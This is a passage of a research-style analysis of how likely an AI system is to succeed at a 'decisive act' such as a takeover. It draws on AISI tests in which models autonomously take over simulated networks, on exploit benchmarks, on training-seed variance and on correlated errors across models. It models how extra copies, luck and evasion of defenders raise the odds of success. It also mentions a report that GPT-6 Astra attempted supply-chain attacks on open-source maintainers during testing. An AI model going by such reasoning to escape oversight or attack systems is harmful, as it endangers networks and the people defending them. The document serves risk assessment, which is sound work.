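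Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, traces the loss to the fact that a model's probabilities must add up to one. Suppose one strategy solves nine tasks in ten, another solves only the tenth, and a model picks the first strategy 80% of the time. The model succeeds on 74% of single attempts, and with 100 attempts per task it will almost certainly solve every task. If training raises its use of the first strategy to 99.9%, the single-attempt rate rises to 90%. But the model now has less than a 10% chance of solving the tenth task in 100 attempts, so coverage falls to 91%.

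Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one able to solve certain tasks, training that raises the single-attempt success rate must make the model worse at some task. If, in addition, only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest tasks, the base model is certain to overtake the trained model given enough attempts. But if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every task, training can improve the model on all tasks at once. The disagreement is then about whether the strategies of real models are specialised in the way the theorem assumes.

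Part of the base models' advantage may come from lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) found that a base model often reached the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, which inflated its coverage. Yue and colleagues had checked for this by hand and found that, of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems their base model solved, it solved 24 at least once with sound reasoning. A decisive act that succeeded through faulty reasoning would still count, though. The better objection is that guessing a number is much easier than guessing one's way through a long plan, so lucky guesses on mathematics tests are weak evidence about such an act.

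Other results suggest that training has little effect in either direction. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the versions they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit and from being right more consistently. Solving problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only about five of those successes held up. However, eight attempts are too few to show what would happen after hundreds.

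Studies of agents that use tools over many steps suggest the opposite. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the trained agent's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reported that trained agents stayed ahead as attempts increased, across several training methods and kinds of model. In *AuXSpec* (2026), where models wrote formal descriptions of what programs should do, the trained model reached 96.3% coverage, compared with 85.7% for its starting version after 256 attempts. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting version never solved, and the starting version solved only one that the trained model never did.

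Two studies help reconcile these findings. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning raised coverage at 128 attempts only on problems beyond the original training, and only when the practice problems were slightly too hard for the model. On familiar problems, it raised only the single-attempt rate. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes training a trillion-parameter model, reports that coverage at 1,024 attempts rose early and then levelled off, while the single-attempt rate kept climbing.

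A decisive act would resemble the agent tasks more than the mathematics tests, since it would involve many steps and little direct practice. The evidence for widening is therefore more relevant, although most of it comes from small models and none of it from tasks on which *p* is close to one in a million. When success is that rare, training could have a large effect in either direction. If training lowered *p* from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, the chance of at least one success in a thousand independent attempts would fall from 63% to 1%. The reverse change would raise it from 1% to 63%. A developer that compared only single-attempt scores before and after training would probably not notice either change.

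## Test results on how attempts, training runs and models differ

When one AI succeeds at something that most AIs fail at, it may have been lucky during that attempt, its model may have turned out unusually well in training, or its developer may have spent more on it. If success depends on luck during the attempt, running more copies adds risk. If it depends on luck in training, all copies of a model share that luck, so the risk depends more on how many models developers train. An advantage that comes from spending more is the easiest to foresee, because people usually have some idea which models cost the most.

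### Attempts on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests leading models, builds simulated computer networks and has models try to take them over without human help. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

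The three complete attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's 220 or so steps, so the seven failures averaged about 18, only slightly more than the average attempt by Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's complete attempts went about 14 steps further than its average failure, which is more than twice the gap between the two models' averages. Some of the failures might have succeeded if they had run longer, since AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), when performance was still improving.

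*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

In December 2026 AISI published results for a harder network, "Zero Energy", which lacks the deliberate weak route that The Last Ones has for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated equipment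 fault.

Ten or twelve attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, so the last column below shows the range of true rates compatible with each result. A model with a true rate at the bottom of the range would do at least this well only one time in twenty, and a model at the top would do at least this badly only one time in twenty.

| Network | Model | Successes | Compatible success rates |
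|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–26% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 9–61% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 9–61% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 30–85% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 9–61% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 76–100% |
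| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 78–100% |

Even GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record is compatible with failing more than one attempt in five. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would lower the bottom of that model's range to 66%. The increase from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is also weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the nine successes were spread at random across the twenty attempts, the newer checkpoint would get at least six of them 18% of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it was stronger.

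If we take the observed rates on the network The Last Ones at face value, only about a fifth of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between the four models and checkpoints in the table. The rest comes from differences between attempts by the same model or checkpoint. On the other network, Zero Energy, all of the variation is between models.

### What the Zero Energy test left out

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so the results do not show what the public can do with these models. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further caveats from AISI's technical report. Some standard Windows protections were off, the software lacked the latest updates, and the goal was narrow. The network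 was also small, with no real users or cloud services.

A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network. The test therefore can't show how often they would have got in from outside, and AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. AISI still regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' performance.

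The lack of defenders matters a lot for a decisive act, because the attempts varied much more in speed than in outcome. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and its median run took 15.4 hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). All 12 runs would have failed if defenders had shut the model out after five hours, and about half would have succeeded if they had done so after 15.4 hours.

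If the time limit were just long enough for the fastest run, the success rate would be about one in twelve, and ten copies attacking ten similar networks would have a 58% chance of at least one success. So a model that always succeeds without interference can still need luck to finish before anyone notices.

### How long luck between copies matters

Extra copies make the most difference when *p* is well away from both 0 and 1, and none when a model always succeeds or can't do the task at all. With a 30% success rate, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. With a 60% rate, they have a 99% chance. Five attempts therefore narrow the gap between the two Mythos checkpoints on The Last Ones from 30 percentage points to 16.

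In a large population, though, even a very small *p* can count as "well away from 0". A *p* of 0.1% makes at least one success likely among a thousand independent attempts, yet a model with that *p* would fail all ten runs of an AISI-style test 99% of the time. Opus 4.6's ten failures on The Last Ones are consistent with a model that can't succeed, but also with one that would succeed once in a thousand attempts, or even once in five. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are similarly inconclusive, since even a dozen failures would still allow a *p* of 22%, and AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A large population may therefore be dangerous for some time before a test of this size records its first success.

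METR's measurements give some idea of how quickly *p* might pass through the middle range. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, if the failure rate stays constant throughout a task, successive models would go from a 10% to a 90% chance of completing a given task in about 16 months. On the other curve that Ord compared, with the steepness that fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this would take about 23 months.

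The jump on Zero Energy was much faster than METR's pace. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If Sol had a 20% chance of success, four months of progress at METR's pace would have raised that chance to about 47% on the faster of the two curves. A model with a 47% chance would succeed on all 12 attempts in only about one of every 8,000 sets of 12.

One reason for the mismatch is that METR's curves pool many tasks. A pooled success rate can climb gradually even if models go from almost always failing to reliably succeeding at each task within months, because the change comes at different times for different tasks. Success rates on AISI's short expert-level hacking exercises rose gradually. No model could do any of them before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

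The Astra models may also have had an ability that Sol lacked. AISI reports that they treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, and that it had not seen models do this in its earlier networks. If Zero Energy can only be solved this way, a model without that ability would nearly always fail.

But success on a long task can jump suddenly even when no single ability is new. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security-testing company Irregular, compared the two generations on short exercises. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and using software flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and 85%. By the arithmetic of the 20-step example, a model that succeeds at each step 85% of the time completes all 20 steps only 4% of the time.

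If the task and defences stay fixed, luck between copies may decide the outcome for only one or two model generations. But defences against a real takeover would change, and the relevant skills do not all improve together. Irregular found that evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, barely changed, averaging 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra. It also did not see GPT-6 Astra succeed against fully hardened targets. If a decisive act depends on staying hidden from alert defenders, *p* could stay in the middle range for much longer than it did on Zero Energy.

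### Training runs that differ only by chance

Training involves chance too. Developers start a model with random weights and feed it training data in a random order, and a number called the *random seed* determines both. Two runs with the same design and data but different seeds produce different models.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They trained 200 models of each size, varying only the random seed. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers, which a model can add reliably only if it has learned a general method. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that had not. They found a similar split in a counting task, with 250 seeds per size.

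The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped once successful models outnumbered the rest. A researcher who trained only one model of each size might therefore see a sudden leap or a smooth improvement, depending on the random seeds. Some models succeeded at much smaller sizes than most needed, so the typical model of a given size can be a poor guide to the best.

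Zhao and colleagues then looked for the same effect in language models. Training one from scratch 80 times would have taken too much computing power, so for each run they took an existing model, Qwen2.5, reset its last layers to random values and continued its training. The training text was mostly news, with some questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When these questions made up 10% of the text, the 80 models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. Some scored close to zero because they had never learned to answer in the required format, and the others scored at least as well as guessing. All 80 models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around the level of guessing or better, but models of this size also split into two groups when the text contained fewer questions.

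These splits did not show up in the models' *training loss*, the usual measure of how well a model predicts its training text. The distribution of losses across seeds had a single smooth peak. Two models can therefore have about the same loss even though only one has a particular skill.

Differences between training runs of the same design may also shrink as models grow. Statisticians divide a model's prediction error into *bias*, which remains after averaging the predictions of many models trained in the same way, and *variance*, which is how far individual models stray from that average. Several studies of neural networks found that variance rises with size at first, peaks near the size at which a network can fit its training data exactly, and then falls. If today's leading models are well past that peak, two training runs of one design should produce nearly the same model. In one of those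 studies, however, the result depends on the ratio of training examples to the data's dimensionality (how many numbers describe each example), and at some ratios variance keeps rising.

Zhao and colleagues found a case in which larger models differed more from one another. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct rule of English grammar and a cruder rule based on word order. On sentences that distinguish the two rules, most three-layer models scored around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but they did not all learn the same one. Size may therefore reduce variation on familiar tasks but leave much of it where the training data allows more than one solution.

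Chance in training limits how much many attempts by one model can help, as the shared blind spot does. If only one training run in ten produces a model capable of some act, using more copies of a single model can't raise the chance of a success above 10%, whereas ten separate training runs would have a 65% chance of producing at least one capable model.

Nobody knows how large this effect is in leading models, because training one many times would be far too expensive. Testing a finished model shows how that run turned out. It is riskier to conclude that a new model lacks some ability from the results of an earlier run of the same design or a smaller trial version.

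### How far the leading model stands out

The leading model's margin depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared models on writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to do something the software should prevent. All the flaws were known ones that developers had since fixed.

On ExploitGym, which contains 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 within the two-hour limit and Opus 4.6 on 15. On ExploitBench, which contains 41 flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview gained the highest level of control on 21 flaws when given six attempts at each. No other model reached that level on any flaw under the same conditions, though one did on two flaws with the help of proprietary software. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself on both tests, and the creators of ExploitBench checked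 Anthropic's results on that test.

Mythos Preview's lead looks smaller in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) than in those results, which make the model look like an extreme outlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. It found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, the nearest rival, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Mythos Preview was therefore perhaps four months ahead of GPT-5.5, though the two intervals overlap.

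Both descriptions can be right. If a task is so hard that most models nearly always fail, a lead of a few months can multiply the success rate by ten. The same lead may not show up on an easier test, and Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on several of the tests first used to compare them. Some early comparisons also used a weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was about as capable as GPT-5.5. For a decisive act, the ratio of success rates matters more than the lead in months, but nobody can infer that ratio from a test of a different difficulty.

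A small lead in ability can also bring a large lead in rewards when the prizes are unequal. Cheng and colleagues tested models in a simulation of 12 real thefts from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview took $35 million, $15 million more than the next best model, mostly because it was the only model to break all 12 contracts.

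OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra soon overtook Mythos Preview. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, gives its score on ExploitGym as 42.4%. Mythos Preview's 157 successes on ExploitGym amount to 17.5%, but the settings may have differed, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. The perfect ExploitBench score also overstates what GPT-6 Astra can do, because the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

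GPT-6 Astra did not lead on every test. According to noze, it came last among the models compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when the models could use tools. It came third on an index of coding agents. If a decisive act required several skills, the model most likely to succeed might not be the one with the most alarming score on any single test.

### Better models and bigger budgets

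A leading model can also look more exceptional than it is because people spend more on running it. Epoch AI examined this possibility for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Among 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organisations could search far more than before. Epoch AI could not tell how many of the flaws an earlier model would have found on the same budget.

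Some evidence suggests that earlier models would have found many of these flaws. AISLE, a startup, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a widely used and thoroughly checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its clearer advantages were that it generally raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

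Many cheap attempts can therefore substitute for a better model at finding flaws, as the OpenBSD search also suggests. Writing exploits seems to be different. About 11 independent attempts by Opus 4.6 at each flaw in ExploitGym would have matched Mythos Preview's 17.5% if Opus 4.6 had the same 1.7% chance on every flaw. But its chance must have varied widely from flaw to flaw. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, 250 attempts by the DeepSeek model at each software issue were equivalent to fewer than five independent ones, so Opus 4.6 might have needed hundreds of attempts per flaw, or might never have caught up. Nobody appears to have run that comparison. The exploit results show that the better model wins when each gets a few tries, but not how many tries the weaker model would need to catch up.

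### Why leading models are not random draws

Only a handful of developers can afford to train frontier models, and each trains few, whereas the formulas for the best of many draws treat the leading model as the luckiest member of a large random sample. The best of five draws from a normal distribution averages only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and five draws are far too few to show whether the tail is normal or much longer.

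These models differ mainly because developers choose how much computing power to buy, which data to collect and which skills to train, rather than because of chance. Suppose one developer invests more, giving its model an expected lead of 10 points on a test, and luck in training shifts each model's score with a standard deviation of 3 points. The rival's model would then finish ahead less than 1% of the time. If both developers had invested equally, each model would have an even chance of leading, but the gap would rarely exceed 8 points.

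The leader's own models may also be helping to widen the gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings: capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. If so, the developer with the best model has an advantage in building the next one, and who leads next depends partly on who leads now. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. GPT-6 Astra also quickly overtook Mythos Preview on exploit tests, which suggests that any such advantage has not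 yet been enough to keep rivals behind.

An unusually capable model is easier to anticipate, at least for its developer, when it results from investment rather than luck. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that preliminary tests could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. Outside testers have less time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, days before its launch, and published the results about two weeks after the launch.

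## Measurements of how often different models make the same errors

If models from several developers all attempted a decisive act, each extra model would raise the chance that at least one succeeds only to the extent that it could succeed where the others failed. Researchers usually study this by counting the errors that models share. When every answer is either right or wrong, measuring the correlation between two models' errors gives the same result as measuring the correlation between their successes.

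### Programs written separately that failed together

Engineers faced the same question decades before language models. To make critical software more reliable, some had several people write the same program separately, ran all the versions at once and acted on the majority's output. The expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

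Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students were told not to discuss the project, and programs from both universities shared failures. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Testing may also catch one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions, leaving a disproportionate number of shared faults.

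According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee made the first major breakthrough in modelling this, by letting inputs vary in difficulty. Suppose that a program picked at random fails on a given input with probability *q*. Two programs written separately then both fail on it with probability *q*². Averaging over all inputs gives:

Chance that both fail = (average *q*)² + variance of *q*

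If *q*, the chance that a program fails on a given input, is 10% on one input in a hundred and zero on the rest, each program fails on average once in a thousand tests. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million tests, but they fail together once in 10,000. This can happen even if the programmers never influenced each other. Attempts that share an unknown chance of success are correlated for the same reason.

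Writing several versions was still worthwhile, because no more than eight of the 27 programs failed any one test, so a majority vote would have been right on all one million tests. In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that the method makes software somewhat more reliable, but no agreement on how much. Joint failures can therefore be ten times as common as they would be if the versions failed independently, while a failure by every version remains very rare.

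### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in language models, using answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where 349 models had answered questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

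More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared about 14 percentage points more of their wrong answers than two average models. Having the same developer added only about 2 points. On the Hugging Face questions, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, a shared developer 7 and a shared architecture 8. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Company names may therefore be a poor guide to how many separate models there are.

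Accuracy can also distort such comparisons. If two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, and so match on 82% by chance alone. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that corrects for this, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and takes account of the probability each model assigns to each option. This paper, too, finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

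The argument from many attempts, however, depends on whether models fail at the same tasks, not on whether they fail in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model and 84.3% for a majority vote.

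### Measured effective numbers

Several studies summarise shared errors with the Kish effective number, which suits averages and votes but usually understates the chance of at least one success. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied it to simulated betting markets, in which the price of a share in each answer reflects the group's belief. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, bet on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer.

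The ten copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (the Kish number). Their market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy's 70.2%. With 5 to 40 copies, the Kish number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 and accuracy hardly changed.

The copies could see the market price before they traded, which might have made their forecasts more alike. But copies of Llama that answered separately still had a correlation of 0.59, and the average correlation between copies of the same model was 0.68 across four small models. The correlation between different models was 0.40, which would make a group of ten worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

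Results for larger models are similar. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. On two similar tests they were equivalent to 2.4 and 2.5, while groups of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

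Using models from different companies helped little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the Kish number fell to 1.9, partly because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

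The highest error correlations between models from different companies come from forecasts of real events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

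These correlations partly reflect how Spiro defines an error, which is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). If every event were a coin toss, two forecasters who correctly said 50% each time would have perfectly correlated errors. So some of the 0.74 to 0.82 correlation must come from events that were hard for anyone to foresee, but not all of it, because the Metaculus crowd's average squared error was only about half the models'.

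*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates errors that belong to the question from errors that belong to the individual answer. When small models made rough numerical estimates, the errors of two copies of a model had a correlation of 0.91 across questions. For any one question in any one run, the correlation was almost zero, because the copies drew their answers independently from a distribution centred on the wrong number. Some runs used a different version of the prompt, which alone produced a correlation of up to 0.65 between copies of one model in the same run. A shared prompt can therefore make copies more alike than shared weights alone do.

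*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared repeated answers from one strong model with answers from six models of similar accuracy. The table shows Chen's results beside the others. The number in brackets is 1/rho, the upper limit on the Kish number however large the group.

| Task | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 (1.5) | 0.40 (2.5) |
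| Exam questions (Chen) | 0.80 (1.3) | 0.42 (2.4) |
| Rough numerical estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 0.91 (1.1) | 0.59 (1.7) |
| Relations between sentences (Kohli) | not measured | 0.39 (2.6) |
| Forecasts of events (Spiro) | not measured | 0.77 (1.3) |

In all three studies that measured both, different models were less alike than copies of one model, but still far from independent.

Letting models debate each other makes their answers more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how varied a group's answers were, whether or not they were right. On free-form mathematics problems, 30 copies of a small model that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's produced about as much variety as six independent copies. After debate, they produced only as much as 1.8 independent copies. On multiple-choice questions, debating groups never produced much more variety than 1.2 independent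 copies. Changing the number of peers each copy saw or the number of rounds did not remove the ceiling, but mixing different models lowered the correlation. However, the extra variety without debate was mostly in wrong answers, since the ceiling on correctness remained with or without debate.

### How often every model fails

The most direct evidence about the chance that at least one model succeeds is how often every model in a group fails the same question. Chen measured this for up to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column below shows how often at least one other model succeeded when the best model failed.

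| Questions | Models | Best model right | At least one right | Best model's failures that another model solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 68% |
| Competition programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 55% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Colombian law, multiple choice | 15 | 90.5% | 98.4% | 83% |

The multiple-choice figures overstate how often at least one model can find the answer, because 52 models guessing at random among four options would almost certainly include one right guess. When Chen asked 79 of the science questions again without the options, there were ten that no model answered correctly. An AI attempting a decisive act would have no list of options to choose from, so the mathematics and programming results are more relevant. Even there, another model solved more than half of the problems that the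 best one failed to solve. Some of those successes may have been luck, and the best model might also have succeeded on a second attempt.

Some of the shared failures may come from faulty grading or mistakes in the answer key, either of which could make all 67 models appear to fail the same problem. The best score on MATH-500 was 83.6%, which is low for leading models of 2026, and Chen warns that the automatic grading is sensitive to how it extracts answers from a model's text. Every model failed on only 17 mathematics problems and five programming problems, so a few such errors would matter. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, a much weaker model solved nearly all of a similar sample when given enough attempts, so probably few of these problems are beyond every model.

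Chen also tried to predict how often all 67 models would fail on the same problem from the correlations between pairs of models. A standard statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of the mathematics problems, but they failed on 5.2%. The prediction was exact for two models and became steadily worse as Chen added more. Chen explains that every model fails on a small set of problems, which pairwise correlations barely reflect. Chen also proves that pairwise figures cannot determine how often three or more models all fail. Forecasts based on pairwise correlations can therefore overestimate the chance that at least one model succeeds.

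Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market also shows how correlation lowers the chance of at least one success. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Five or six independent firms would have left about the same share without an interview. Many of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, just as an act may be beyond the ability of every current model.

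### Proposed causes

Researchers have suggested four main reasons why separately developed models make the same errors.

All the major developers train on large parts of the public internet, so their models absorb the same mistakes and gaps. Spiro found that the models were too confident about much the same topics as human forecasters on Metaculus had been before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the models learned this from people. The comparison covered only five topic areas. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between copies of a Llama model that had been trained only to predict text.

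After initial training, developers train models towards answers that people or other models prefer. Begin and colleagues tested one such method, direct preference optimisation, by comparing published versions of the Tulu 3 models from before and after it. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Later reinforcement learning on the smaller model added 0.03, which is within the margin of error. In a separate pair of models, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier version was barely better than guessing.

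These comparisons are good evidence that preference training makes a model more consistent with itself. Each one compared copies of a single model, so they do not show that the training makes different companies' models more alike. Much of the effect could come from the model giving its most common answer more often. Reducing the randomness of Llama's word choice had a similar effect, raising the correlation from 0.54 to 0.85 with little change in accuracy.

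Whoever runs the copies can make their errors less correlated. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy. Greatly increasing the randomness lowered it to 0.21, but accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%.

Similar architecture may explain some of the shared errors. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face results, models with the same base architecture shared more errors. But models with the same architecture often share much of their training too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture.

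In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which can pass on the second model's errors as well as its skills. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest distillation as a possible reason models are so similar, along with shared data, architecture and training methods. They did not test how much it contributes.

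Tieman and Markou tested whether shared failures can be predicted without knowing their causes. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' responses became when a program compressed them together rather than separately. After correcting for length and character frequency, they treated large reductions as a sign that the two models produce text in similar ways. Pairs that differed more on this measure chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated tests.

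The effect was small. The average correlation was −0.22 after adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning, which accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. It was negative on all ten tests, but clearly different from zero on only four. Teams of five chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority vote, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable teams. All five members failed together on only 0.4 fewer questions per 100. Tieman and Markou think the effect is modest partly because the 38 models, from 20 developers, differ so little.

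### The choice of baseline

Any claim that models agree "too much" assumes some level at which they should agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the choice of assumption can determine the result. The paper re-examines data from the study by Kim and colleagues, which Nikhil Garg also co-wrote.

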